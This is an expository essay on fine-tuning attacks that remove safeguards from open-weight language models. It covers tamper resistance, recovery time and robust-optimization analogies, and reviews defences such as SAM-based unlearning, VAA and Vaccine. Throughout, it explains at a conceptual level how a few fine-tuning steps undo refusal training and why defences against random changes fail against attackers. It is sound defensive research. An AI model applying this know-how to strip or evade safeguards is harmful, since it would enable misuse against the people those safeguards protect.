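# Choosing the threat model for fine-tuning attacks on AI safeguards

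## What does it mean to say that a safeguard resists fine-tuning?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary systems.

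Before publishing a model's weights, developers can train in safeguards, which are properties that limit misuse, such as a tendency to decline certain requests or a lack of knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which may remove the safeguard. Doing this on purpose is a fine-tuning attack. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. An attacker could in principle overwrite all the weights with those of another model, so no safeguard survives every change. A claim of resistance therefore has to come with a description of the attacker.

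### Training and fine-tuning

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training compares these probabilities with real text. The loss is a number that is high when the model gave the true continuation a low probability, and low when it gave it a high one. For a fixed set of texts the loss depends only on the weights, so it is a function $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights a little the opposite way:

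$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Training is slow if the rate is too small, and the weights can overshoot the low point of the loss if it is too large. Real training runs compute the gradient on a small batch of examples at a time and use refinements of this rule.

Pretraining applies such steps to an enormous body of text, starting from random weights. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from existing weights, on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens, roughly 1/1,800 as many.

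LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, further reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix by training two thin matrices whose product is the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports that it cut trainable weights 10,000-fold and memory use threefold on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights.

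### Three kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards train a model to withhold a dangerous capability, while others try to remove the capability itself. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same distinction. Refusal training is of the first kind: the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the underlying knowledge stays in the weights. An attacker therefore has little to teach the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) report in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a handful of fine-tuning steps can be enough to undo refusal training.

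Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains a finished model until it performs badly on a chosen subject, such as dangerous virology, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. The attacker then tries to restore the model's performance on that subject.

Filtering works earlier, by removing the material from the data before the model is trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues searched every document for a list of flagged terms, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards that the team added after pretraining. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026),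 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue that this advantage may come more from how the weights happen to represent the model than from the missing data.

A content filter outside the model that screens its inputs or outputs does not count as a safeguard here, because anyone running the model on their own machine can leave the filter out.

### The defender moves first

A developer who finds a fault in a hosted model can withdraw it, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that outside testers had found sycophantic. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, because copies that people have already downloaded keep working, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A successful attack is just as hard to reverse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management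 Framework* that one person can strip the safeguards and pass the altered model on to many others, who then need no skill.

The defender commits to a set of weights at release and cannot change them afterwards. The attacker then inspects those weights and picks an attack. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) stresses that the attacker also decides how long to keep training. It is also prudent to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) makes this the default assumption for any security evaluation, following a rule that cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century.

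This order of moves gives the problem its mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta \in U}\ \max_{a \in A}\ H(a(\theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights that the defender releases. An attack $a$ is a procedure that turns those weights into other weights, $a(\theta)$, and the attack set $A$ contains the attacks under consideration. $H$ measures how much harm the attacked model could do, and $U$ contains the weights that leave the model useful enough to release. For each possible release, the attacker finds the attack in $A$ that makes $H$ highest, and the defender looks for the release in $U$ that makes this maximum as low as possible. To say that a safeguard resists $A$ means that after the worst attack in $A$, $H$ stays at or below a level that the defender named in advance.

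The order of the two operations matters. Suppose there are two attacks and two possible releases, and each release stops a different attack but fails completely against the other. If the defender knew which attack was coming, they could always choose the release that stops it and suffer no harm. But if the defender has to choose first, they always lose, because the attacker can look at the release and use the attack it doesn't stop. Defending against an attack known beforehand is therefore easier than defending against an attacker who chooses after seeing the release.

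The restriction to $U$ rules out defences that work by making the model useless. Tamirisa and colleagues observe, for example, that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) formally requires the defended model to perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks. It also includes an optional condition that harmless fine-tuning should still work at about the usual speed, since otherwise ordinary users would have a reason to undo the defence.

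The maximum is hard to compute. Carlini and colleagues, who studied manipulated inputs to classifiers, describe the exact worst case as usually intractable, and the same difficulty arises with weights. Testers therefore try some attacks and report the worst result they found, which can understate the true maximum but not overstate it. Defenders also approximate when they build the defence. The training objective of Tamirisa and colleagues averages over sampled attacks instead of taking the maximum in the formula above. If nine attacks in ten fail outright and the tenth succeeds completely, the average harm is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the worst case is 1. The worst case matters more because real attackers do not choose their method at random.

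### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies $A$ and $H$. Carlini and colleagues define it by the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For fine-tuning attacks, it helps to divide capabilities into what the attacker may do and how much they may spend, which gives four parts: goal, access, permitted actions and budget.

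The attacker wants a model that is harmful and still capable. Zloczower and colleagues measure the two separately. Harmful loss, $L_h$, is the model's average loss on answers that fulfil harmful requests, and capability loss, $L_c$, is its average loss on ordinary tasks; the attacker wants both to be low. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10%. When they dropped this rule, some attacked models scored as very harmful although they had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous in practice. A defender can therefore succeed either by preventing the model from learning harmful behaviour or by ensuring that it loses its general capabilities if it does.

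When a model's weights are open, the attacker has full access to the model. Access is narrower when a company keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service, because the attacker submits data to the company, which can inspect or refuse it.

Permitted actions include the choice of data, loss function, optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps), learning rate and which weights to train. Someone who holds the weights can choose all of these freely, so any limit on them is the defender's assumption. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* considers only supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights. It requires the defence to hold against harmful examples the defender never used, because no defender will have the attacker's dataset.

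The budget is the number of steps or examples, or the amount of computation or money, that the attacker may use. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 fine-tuning steps as an example of a reasonable limit. They also exclude anyone who could pay a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, because such an attacker could train a model without safeguards from scratch. That upper limit is hard to dispute, since no property of the released weights can stop someone who does not need them, but it is far above 500 steps.

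### Recovery time

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes two standards of resistance. Under strong resistance, the model's harmfulness never crosses a set threshold, however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance, it does cross the threshold, but only after enough training steps to exhaust the attacker's budget. Casper and colleagues consider the strong standard out of reach because an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Recent work on defences has a more modest aim. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, describes its method, BECON, as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

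If resistance means delay, its natural measure is a time. Rosati and colleagues define recovery time as the first step at which the loss on the attacker's dataset falls to a threshold $\epsilon$ or below:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; a) = \min\{\,t : L_h(\theta_t) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The weights start at the released $\theta$, and the attack $a$ determines how they change. The recovery time is the number of steps the attack takes to bring the harmful loss down to a chosen threshold, and it is infinite if the loss never gets that low. If the attack involves chance, such as random batches, the definition uses the average loss. The recovery time for a set of attacks is that of the fastest attack in it, and a proved lower bound on this time is a certificate. The safeguard holds against attackers limited to $T$ steps if the recovery time is greater than $T$. A model with low harmful loss may still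 be unusable to the attacker, so a tester also has to check its capability at the same step.

A model with a single weight shows how the quantity behaves. Rosati and colleagues use one whose output is just $\theta$, with squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, where $y$ is the output that the attacker wants. The gradient is $\theta-y$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to $y$ by $1-\eta$ and the loss by $(1-\eta)^2$. After $t$ steps the loss is $(1-\eta)^{2t}L_0$, where $L_0$ is the loss at release. For a learning rate between 0 and 1 and a threshold below $L_0$, solving for the first $t$ at which this reaches $\epsilon$ gives

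$$\tau^{\epsilon} = \left\lceil \frac{\log(L_0/\epsilon)}{-2\log(1-\eta)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole step. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, the recovery times in steps are:

| Distance from $y$ at release | $\eta = 0.1$ | $\eta = 0.5$ | $\eta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 44 | 7 | 1 |

The defender controls the rows and the attacker controls the columns. Releasing the weight ten times further from the harmful target only doubles the number of steps the slow attacker needs, because that number grows with the logarithm of the starting loss. An attacker who picks a learning rate of 1 reaches the target in one step from any starting point. A learning rate that high would usually ruin a large network, and even in the toy model a rate above 2 drives the weight away from the target. But the toy model shows that recovery time depends on both the release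 and the attack, so a claim that a safeguard lasts 22 steps is incomplete without the learning rate.

### How defences represent a future attacker

The defender trains the model before any attack has happened, so the training objective has to include a stand-in for the attack. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defences into four types by the stand-in each uses. The first is a bounded perturbation, where the defender trains the model to stay safe under any change to its weights or internal activations that is smaller than a fixed size. The second is the removal of harmful information, where training strips useful structure from the activations that harmful text produces, which makes an attacker's gradients less effective. The third is a simulated attack, where the defender runs one or more steps of harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked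 version stays harmless or becomes useless. The fourth is a trained link between harmful learning and loss of capability, so that an attacker can make progress on harmful answers but damages the rest of the model in doing so. In all 72 of the attacks that Zloczower and colleagues ran on defended models, harmfulness was higher at the end of the attack than at release.

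## How does robust optimization choose what to protect against?

A bounded perturbation and a simulated attack are both guesses about which future changes a release should withstand. Researchers in robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics, have studied how to make such guesses since the 1970s, in problems such as production planning, portfolio choice and bridge design. The uncertainty in these problems comes mostly from measurement error and chance, not attackers, and several of the field's best tools depend on the absence of an attacker.

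### The uncertainty set and the robust counterpart

In an optimization problem, a planner looks for the decision that minimizes an objective while satisfying a list of constraints. A linear constraint has the form $a^\top x \le d$, where the vector $x$ is the decision, the coefficients $a$ measure how much of a resource each part of the decision uses, and $d$ is the amount available. The planner rarely knows $a$ exactly, and the optimal decision often uses some resource right up to its limit, which leaves no room for error in $a$.

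Small errors can then cause large constraint violations. Lecture slides from Stanford's CME 307 course give an example from Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, using a standard test problem called PILOT4. If each coefficient in one of its constraints can be wrong by up to 0.1%, the worst combination of errors violates the constraint by 450%. In 1,000 simulations, random errors of the same size violated the constraint about half the time, and by more than 150% in 18% of all simulations.

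One response is stochastic programming, which describes the unknown coefficients by a probability distribution. As Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, explain, this requires the planner to know or estimate that distribution. Robust optimization needs only a set of possible values, the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2006), in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, describe its data as "uncertain-but-bounded". Write the true coefficients as $\bar a + \zeta$, where $\bar a$ is the estimate and $\zeta$ the unknown deviation, and let $\mathcal Z$ be the uncertainty set for $\zeta$. The robust counterpart of the problem replaces the original constraint with

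$$(\bar a+\zeta)^\top x \le d \quad \text{for every } \zeta \in \mathcal Z$$

This is the same as requiring

$$\bar a^\top x + \max_{\zeta\in\mathcal Z}\ \zeta^\top x \;\le\; d$$

The second term is a safety margin, the extra amount of the resource that the worst deviation in $\mathcal Z$ would use up. If the uncertainty affects the objective instead of a constraint, the planner minimizes the objective's worst-case value over the set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) call the result the best possible guaranteed value. The formula for tamper resistance also has this form, with the released weights as the decision and the attack set as the uncertainty set.

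Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, state three assumptions behind the method. The planner fixes the decision before the data become known. The constraints must hold for all data in the set, without even small violations. The planner is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data fall inside the set. A robust counterpart therefore gives no guarantee about a deviation just outside the set, however likely it is.

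### Three sets on one constraint

Researchers in the field have largely looked for smaller uncertainty sets. In 1973 A. L. Soyster studied linear problems in which each decision variable's coefficients lie together in a known set. He showed that the robust version is also a linear problem, with every coefficient at its largest possible value. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call this case extremely conservative, because coefficients in general cannot all be at their worst at once. They preferred ellipsoids, which leave out the corners where all the coefficients take their worst values. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim then proposed budgeted sets, which limit how many coefficients may deviate fully.

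A small example shows how much the choice matters. A workshop plans to make one unit of each of ten products. Each unit should take 10 hours of machine time, but could take up to 1 hour more or less. The plan needs 100 hours if the estimates are right, and the planner must decide how many extra hours to reserve.

- The box contains every combination of deviations between −1 and 1. Its margin is the sum of the absolute values of the quantities, $\sum_i |x_i|$.
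- The Euclidean ball of radius $\Omega$ contains the deviations with $\sqrt{\sum_i \zeta_i^2} \le \Omega$. Its margin is $\Omega\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}$. A general ellipsoid is a stretched ball, useful when some coefficients vary more than others or tend to move together.
- The budgeted set contains the deviations that are each at most 1 in size and together at most $\Gamma$. When $\Gamma$ is a whole number, its margin is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest quantities. (This budget limits deviations, and is unrelated to the money or computation that an attacker spends.)

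Every quantity $x_i$ is 1 here, which gives the margins below. The last column is for the case where the workshop has only 100 hours in total and all ten quantities shrink equally until the plan fits.

| Uncertainty set | Worst deviations in the set | Margin (hours) | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | all ten at 1 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Ball, radius 2 | all ten at 0.63 | 6.3 | 5.9% |
| Budget of 4 | any four at 1 | 4 | 3.8% |

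Now suppose that six products each take a full hour longer than planned, so the plan needs 106 hours. This deviation lies outside both sets, because its Euclidean length, $\sqrt6 \approx 2.45$, exceeds the ball's radius of 2, and six full deviations exceed the budget of four. A planner who used the ball reserved 106.3 hours and still has enough time, but one who used the budgeted set reserved 104 and is two hours short.

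The ball's margin was large enough because the constraint depends only on the sum of the deviations. Once the planner has reserved 6.3 hours, the plan survives any deviations that add up to 6.3 hours or less, even those outside the ball. A decision can therefore withstand a much larger set of deviations than the one used to choose it.

How much larger depends on the decision. If the workshop makes only the six products that later run over, the ball's margin is $2\sqrt6$, about 4.9 hours. The six overruns still add 6 hours, so the plan fails. The original plan held because the planner had also reserved time for deviations in the other four products, which didn't occur, so that time could cover the six overruns. Establishing whether protection against one set extends to another therefore takes a separate argument each time.

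### What makes a set a good choice?

According to Qian, Wang and Wen (2015), in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, the two main issues in designing uncertainty sets are whether the resulting problem can be solved and whether the solution is too cautious to be useful. A survey, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), adds a third central question, which is how likely the constraints are to hold if the deviations follow some probability distribution.

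A robust counterpart is hard to solve directly because it contains one constraint for every point in the set, usually infinitely many. For well-behaved sets, an algebraic technique called duality replaces these with a few ordinary constraints, as in the margin formulas above. A linear problem stays linear if the set is a box or a budgeted set. An ellipsoid turns it into a conic quadratic problem, which is harder but still solvable at large scale. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski chose ellipsoids partly because the resulting problems can be solved, and partly because ellipsoids approximate many other convex sets and take little data to describe.

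Where no such algebra is available, Gorissen and colleagues recommend what they call the adversarial approach. The planner starts with a short list of scenarios, often only the expected one, and finds the best decision for that list. The planner then searches the full set for a scenario that breaks this decision, adds it to the list and solves again, stopping when an exact search finds no such scenario. This often takes only a few rounds. Defences that train against simulated attacks are similar, but they lack this stopping rule because nobody can search all fine-tuning runs exactly.

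Linear constraints also let a planner protect against a whole region by checking only its corners, because a decision that satisfies a linear constraint at two points also satisfies it everywhere on the line between them. Gorissen and colleagues note that this shortcut does not carry over to problems that are nonlinear in the uncertain data. The harm a model can do is not a linear function of its weights, so a safeguard that survives two weight changes may still fail at a change halfway between them.

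#### Probability guarantees

A planner who uses a set smaller than the box accepts that some possible deviations will fall outside it, and would like to know how often the constraint will then fail. The answer depends on what the planner knows. If the only knowledge is that each deviation is at most 1 in size, Gorissen and colleagues report, no set smaller than the box gives any guarantee. If the deviations are also independent of one another and average zero, smaller sets do. With $n$ coefficients, the probability that the constraint fails is at most

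$$e^{-\Omega^2/2} \ \text{ for the ball}, \qquad e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)} \ \text{ for the budgeted set}$$

In the workshop, these bounds are 13.5% for the ball of radius 2 and 45% for the budget of four. They are cautious, since the actual chance of failure can be much lower. If each product is independently and equally likely to run an hour over or an hour under, the ball's margin fails in 11 of the 1,024 possible outcomes (about 1.1%) and the budget's margin fails in 56 (about 5.5%).

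The benefit of these assumptions grows with the number of coefficients. To lower the ball's bound to 1%, the planner needs a radius of about 3.03. With ten products, the margin is then 9.6 hours, slightly less than the box's 10. With 1,000 products, it is 96 hours, compared with 1,000 for the box. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows with the square root of their number, while the box has to cover the case where they all go in the same direction.

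A constraint can hold much more often than the deviation lies in the set it is protected against, but people often confuse the two probabilities. Gorissen and colleagues give an example with ten independent, normally distributed deviations of variance 1. A ball that contains the deviation half the time has a radius of about 3.06, yet a constraint protected against that ball holds about 99.9% of the time. (They print a far smaller chance of failure, apparently because they left out a square root.) If the deviations are continuous and symmetric, a constraint protected only against the estimate itself still holds half the time, even though the true value equals the estimate with probability zero. Planners who require the set to contain nearly every likely outcome therefore often end up with more protection than they wanted.

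#### The price of robustness

The lost output in the table is the price of robustness, the performance that the planner gives up in the expected case for protection in bad ones. This loss also affects which set the planner chooses. Gorissen and colleagues describe a procedure in which the planner solves the robust problem, checks the result, and chooses a different set if the solution is too conservative. Choosing a smaller set is reasonable when it means accepting a small, known chance of failure.

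Robust optimization can give up more performance in ordinary conditions than it needs to. Two decisions can have the same worst case while one does better in ordinary conditions, and a method that optimizes only the worst case may return the inferior one. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy by Iancu and Trichakis, which is to solve the robust problem first and then choose, among the decisions with equally good worst cases, the one that performs best in a typical scenario.

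#### Sets built from data

A planner with past observations can build the set from them instead of assuming its shape and size. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2013) do this with statistical hypothesis tests in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*. A test rules out the probability distributions that fit the observations poorly, and they construct the set so that the constraint holds with the desired probability under every remaining distribution. More data rule out more distributions, so the set shrinks and the decision becomes less cautious. The guarantee requires the observations to be independent draws from one distribution and the future deviation to come from that same distribution.

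*Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Johnstone and Cox, 2021) weakens these assumptions. In the simpler version of its method, the planner fits a prediction model on part of the data, measures how far the remaining observations fall from the model's predictions, and makes the set just large enough to include the desired share of them. With 99 remaining observations and a target of 90%, a new observation has a 90% to 91% chance of falling in the set, whatever the distribution. But past and future observations must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. That assumption fails if the future observation comes from someone who has reacted to the earlier ones.

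#### Several sets at once

A planner may also be unsure which shape is right. Dokka, Goerigk and Roy (2018), in *Mixed Uncertainty Sets for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, propose using several sets together. Each set $\mathcal U_j$ gets a weight $p_j$, which expresses how likely or how important it is, and the planner minimizes the weighted sum of the worst cases:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_j p_j \max_{c\in\mathcal U_j} c^\top x$$

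Dokka and colleagues tested the idea on routes through Chicago, using a network of 538 junctions and 1,308 road segments with travel speeds from 271 weekday morning rush hours. They built the sets from three quarters of the recordings and used the rest to test routes between 600 random pairs of start and end points. The convex hull, the smallest convex region around the recorded scenarios, gave the best trade-off between average and worst travel time on the recordings used to build it. On the new recordings it did worse than simple intervals, which they attributed to overfitting. Well-tuned mixtures gave the best trade-offs on new recordings, although ellipsoids alone did better on many individual routes when judged by the average of the worst 5% of cases.

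The convex hull's failure matters to anyone who designs a defence around a list of known attacks. The hull fitted the recorded mornings closely but protected poorly against other mornings in the same city, even though no one had chosen those other mornings to defeat it.

### Limiting the damage outside the set

Every set smaller than the box leaves out some possible deviations, and an ordinary robust counterpart puts no limit on what happens when they occur. Ben-Tal and colleagues motivate their alternative with the example of a communication network. Building the network to keep its usual short delays during an extraordinary surge of traffic would cost too much, but losing most of that traffic would be unacceptable. A sensible operator wants the usual delays most of the time and accepts longer but controlled delays during a surge.

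Their comprehensive robust counterpart treats the uncertainty set as a normal range. Inside it the constraint must hold as before. Outside it, the constraint may fail, but by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the deviation and the normal range:

$$\text{violation}(x,\zeta) \;\le\; \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\zeta,\mathcal Z) \quad \text{for every possible } \zeta$$

The distance is zero inside the set, so the formula includes the original requirement. The sensitivity is $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ forces performance to degrade slowly, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the formula reduces to the ordinary robust counterpart.

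In the workshop, if the budget of four defines the normal range and distance is the total hours of deviation, six full overruns lie 2 hours outside the range and exceed the plan's 104 hours by 2. In general, one more hour of deviation in product $i$ adds $x_i$ hours of machine time, so the rule holds for a given $\alpha$ exactly when the plan satisfies the constraint inside the range and makes no more than $\alpha$ units of any product. The original plan satisfies the rule with $\alpha = 1$. A planner who wants $\alpha = 0.5$ has to halve every quantity or spread production over more products.

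Ben-Tal and colleagues show that many linear problems remain solvable with this extra requirement. For a safeguard, the corresponding claim would cover attacks beyond the tested budget, for example by bounding how much harmfulness rises with each additional 100 fine-tuning steps. Such a bound is more informative than a claim that the safeguard survives 500 steps, which doesn't rule out total failure at step 501. But it is also much harder to prove, because it has to hold for all attacks beyond that budget.

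### When an opponent chooses the deviation

Now suppose a saboteur who has read the plan causes the workshop's overruns. If coin tosses decided them, the overruns would exceed the ball's margin of 6.3 hours about 1.1% of the time. A saboteur who can slow down every product adds an hour to each of the ten, so the total overrun is 10 hours and the plan always fails. With 1,000 products, the saboteur adds 1,000 hours, more than ten times the 96-hour margin that kept the chance of failure below 1% under coin tosses.

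The bounds relied on deviations cancelling, but an opponent chooses deviations that don't cancel. The resulting gap grows with the number of weights. If all 6.9 billion weights of a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* affected some quantity equally and linearly, shifting each weight by the same small amount in the most damaging direction would change that quantity about 83,000 times as much as typical random shifts of that size. Real weights do not affect outputs equally or linearly, but the comparison shows why testing with random noise reveals little about what an attacker who can follow the gradient could do.

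Historical data have the same weakness. They describe attacks on earlier defences, and once an attacker has seen the new defence, the next attack need not come from the same distribution. Weighted mixtures of sets also fail, as averages over sampled attacks do, because an opponent who can choose from any of the sets will use the most damaging one.

The guarantee inside the set still holds against an opponent, because it doesn't depend on probabilities. If a saboteur can slow down only four products, a margin of 4 hours always suffices. The set must therefore describe what the opponent can do rather than what usually happens. When delays happen by chance, a planner who shrinks the set because protection requires too large a margin can estimate how much the probability of failure rises, but an opponent can still make the moves that the smaller set leaves out.

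Any protection a plan gives outside its set is also less reliable against an opponent than against chance. The ball's margin covered six full overruns, a deviation of length 2.45. A saboteur limited to that same length could instead slow all ten products by 0.77 hours each, for a total of 7.7 hours, and the plan would fail. Surviving one deviation outside the set is therefore weak evidence that the plan would survive others of equal size.

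Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that a planner who must choose a robust solution before seeing the data can do as well in the worst case as one who sees the data first, provided that the coefficients in each linear constraint vary independently of those in the other constraints and the possible decisions lie in a bounded region. The result fails when the same uncertainty links several constraints. They give a two-variable example in which two coefficients always add up to 2, so one rises as the other falls. Some decision works for each possible pair of values, but no single decision works for all of them. Defending a model is more like this second case, as with the two attacks and two releases in the previous section.

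#### Sets that depend on the decision

Sometimes the planner's decision changes what can go wrong, which the fixed uncertainty sets described so far don't reflect. For example, a workshop that could make 100 different products needs a budget of 20 to keep the bound for the budgeted set at 13.5% if it makes all of them, but only 10 if it makes 25, because fewer products can run over. A planner who fixes the budget at 20 in advance protects a small plan more than this bound requires. Poss (2013) develops algorithms for problems in which a more general function of the decision replaces the constant budget, and measures how much this lowers the price of robustness in shortest-path and network-design problems.

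With fine-tuning attacks this dependence is unavoidable. The weight changes that an attack set $A$ can produce depend on the released weights $\theta$ from which the attacks start. They are

$$\Delta(\theta) = \{\,a(\theta)-\theta : a\in A\,\}$$

and the defender's problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta\in U}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta(\theta)}\ H(\theta+\delta)$$

The defender's choice of $\theta$ now affects both how much harm a given change does and which changes the attacker can reach. In the single-weight model from the previous section, 22 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 cover about 90% of the distance to the harmful target. The same attack therefore moves the weight by about 0.9 if the release is 1 away from the target, and by about 9 if it is 10 away. A defender who assumes one fixed radius for both releases will misjudge how far the attack can move the weight in at least one of them.

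## Is a bounded change to the weights the right attacker?

The simplest way to represent a future attacker leaves out training altogether. The defender assumes that the attacker can replace the released weights with any others within a fixed distance, and trains the model so that the safeguard survives even the worst replacement. The uncertainty set is then a ball around the release:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\delta)$$

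Here $\delta$ is the change to the weights, $\|\delta\|$ is its Euclidean length, and $\rho$ is the radius of the ball. $L$ is a loss that is low when the safeguard works, such as the model's loss on refusals of harmful requests.

### The worst small change

Nobody can search a ball in several billion dimensions exactly, but a small ball has an easy approximate answer. Over short distances the loss is close to a linear function of the change:

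$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+\delta^\top\nabla L(\theta)$$

Among all changes of length $\rho$, the one that raises the right-hand side most points in the same direction as the gradient. The worst change is therefore

$$\delta^{*}=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}$$

and it raises the loss by about $\rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$. If a model with two weights has the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, the worst change of length 0.1 is (0.06, 0.08), and the loss rises by 0.5. This is the ball's safety margin from the workshop example, with the gradient in place of the production quantities. The workshop's margin was exact because its constraint was linear. Here the formula is reliable only while the radius is small enough for the loss to stay nearly linear.

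*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020) introduced SAM, a training method built on this formula. SAM first computes the gradient and uses it to move the weights to the worst nearby point. It then computes a second gradient there and applies it to the original weights, so each training step requires two gradient computations instead of one. SAM was designed to improve accuracy rather than security. Earlier work had linked good performance on new data to flat regions of the loss, where nearby weights do about equally well, and SAM steers training toward such regions. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, it cut one network's error rate from 2.2% to 1.6%. Foret and colleagues recommend a default radius of 0.05.

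### Four defences built on the idea

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses SAM to protect unlearning. Its training objective combines a forget loss, which is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, with a retain loss, which is low when the model still handles other text well. The paper applies the worst weight change only to the forget loss, so the ball represents an attacker who tries to restore the knowledge with a weight change of length at most 0.01, the paper's chosen radius.

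They measure forgetting by the model's error rate on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Their results suggest that a defender should perturb all the weights an attacker might change. One unlearning method they tested, RMU, alters only layers 5 to 7 of a 32-layer model. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 during training gave more resistance than perturbing layers 5 to 7 alone, but the gain over training without SAM was still small. After the attacker had fine-tuned on 20 examples, the error rate was 42% with SAM and 39% without it. For negative preference optimization (NPO), which isn't confined to a few layers, the error rate was 70% with SAM and 57% without it.

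Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) also perturb the weights in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, but they look for the worst group of training examples too. They first fine-tune an aligned model on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples, and record which safety prompts it begins to answer harmfully. Those prompts form the vulnerable group, and the rest form another. During the actual training, a sampler is more likely to pick a group when its loss is high, and the method applies the worst weight change for the chosen group.

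Chen and colleagues tested the method, known as VAA, by fine-tuning a Llama model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful and the rest from a sentiment-classification task. The harmful score, the share of answers to new harmful prompts that a classifier judges unsafe, was reported as 32.9% with ordinary safety training, 26.4% with VAA without grouping, and 20.0% with the full method.

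*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) perturbs activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Huang, Hu and Liu observed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the activations that safety prompts produce, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. In a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, this happens because changing the matrix by $\Delta W$ moves the output by $\Delta W\,x$. Vaccine adds the worst activation shift of a fixed total length (the radius), spread over all layers, and trains the model to refuse despite it. Raising the radius from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score after an attack from 54.4% to 44.2%, but also lowered accuracy on the user's own task from 94.4% to 89.0%.

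T-Vaccine restricts the shift to a few layers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that perturbing about the first 20 layers of a 32-layer model left a harmful score of 14.6% after an attack, compared with 23.8% when they perturbed all 32. Their method perturbs and trains eight layers at each step, favouring those with large gradients on harmful text, and reached 15.0%. (Scores from different papers are not comparable. On similar attacks against the same 7-billion-weight model, Huang and colleagues measured 48.2% for Vaccine.)

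The larger set gave less protection here, which couldn't happen if the real attack were the worst case in the set and training solved the problem exactly. Fine-tuning doesn't produce that worst case, so effort can go into protecting directions that matter little to the attack. For the same reason, the radius is a poor guide to resistance. When Liu and colleagues raised T-Vaccine's radius from 1 to 6, the harmful score varied between 10.6% and 19.8% with no clear trend.

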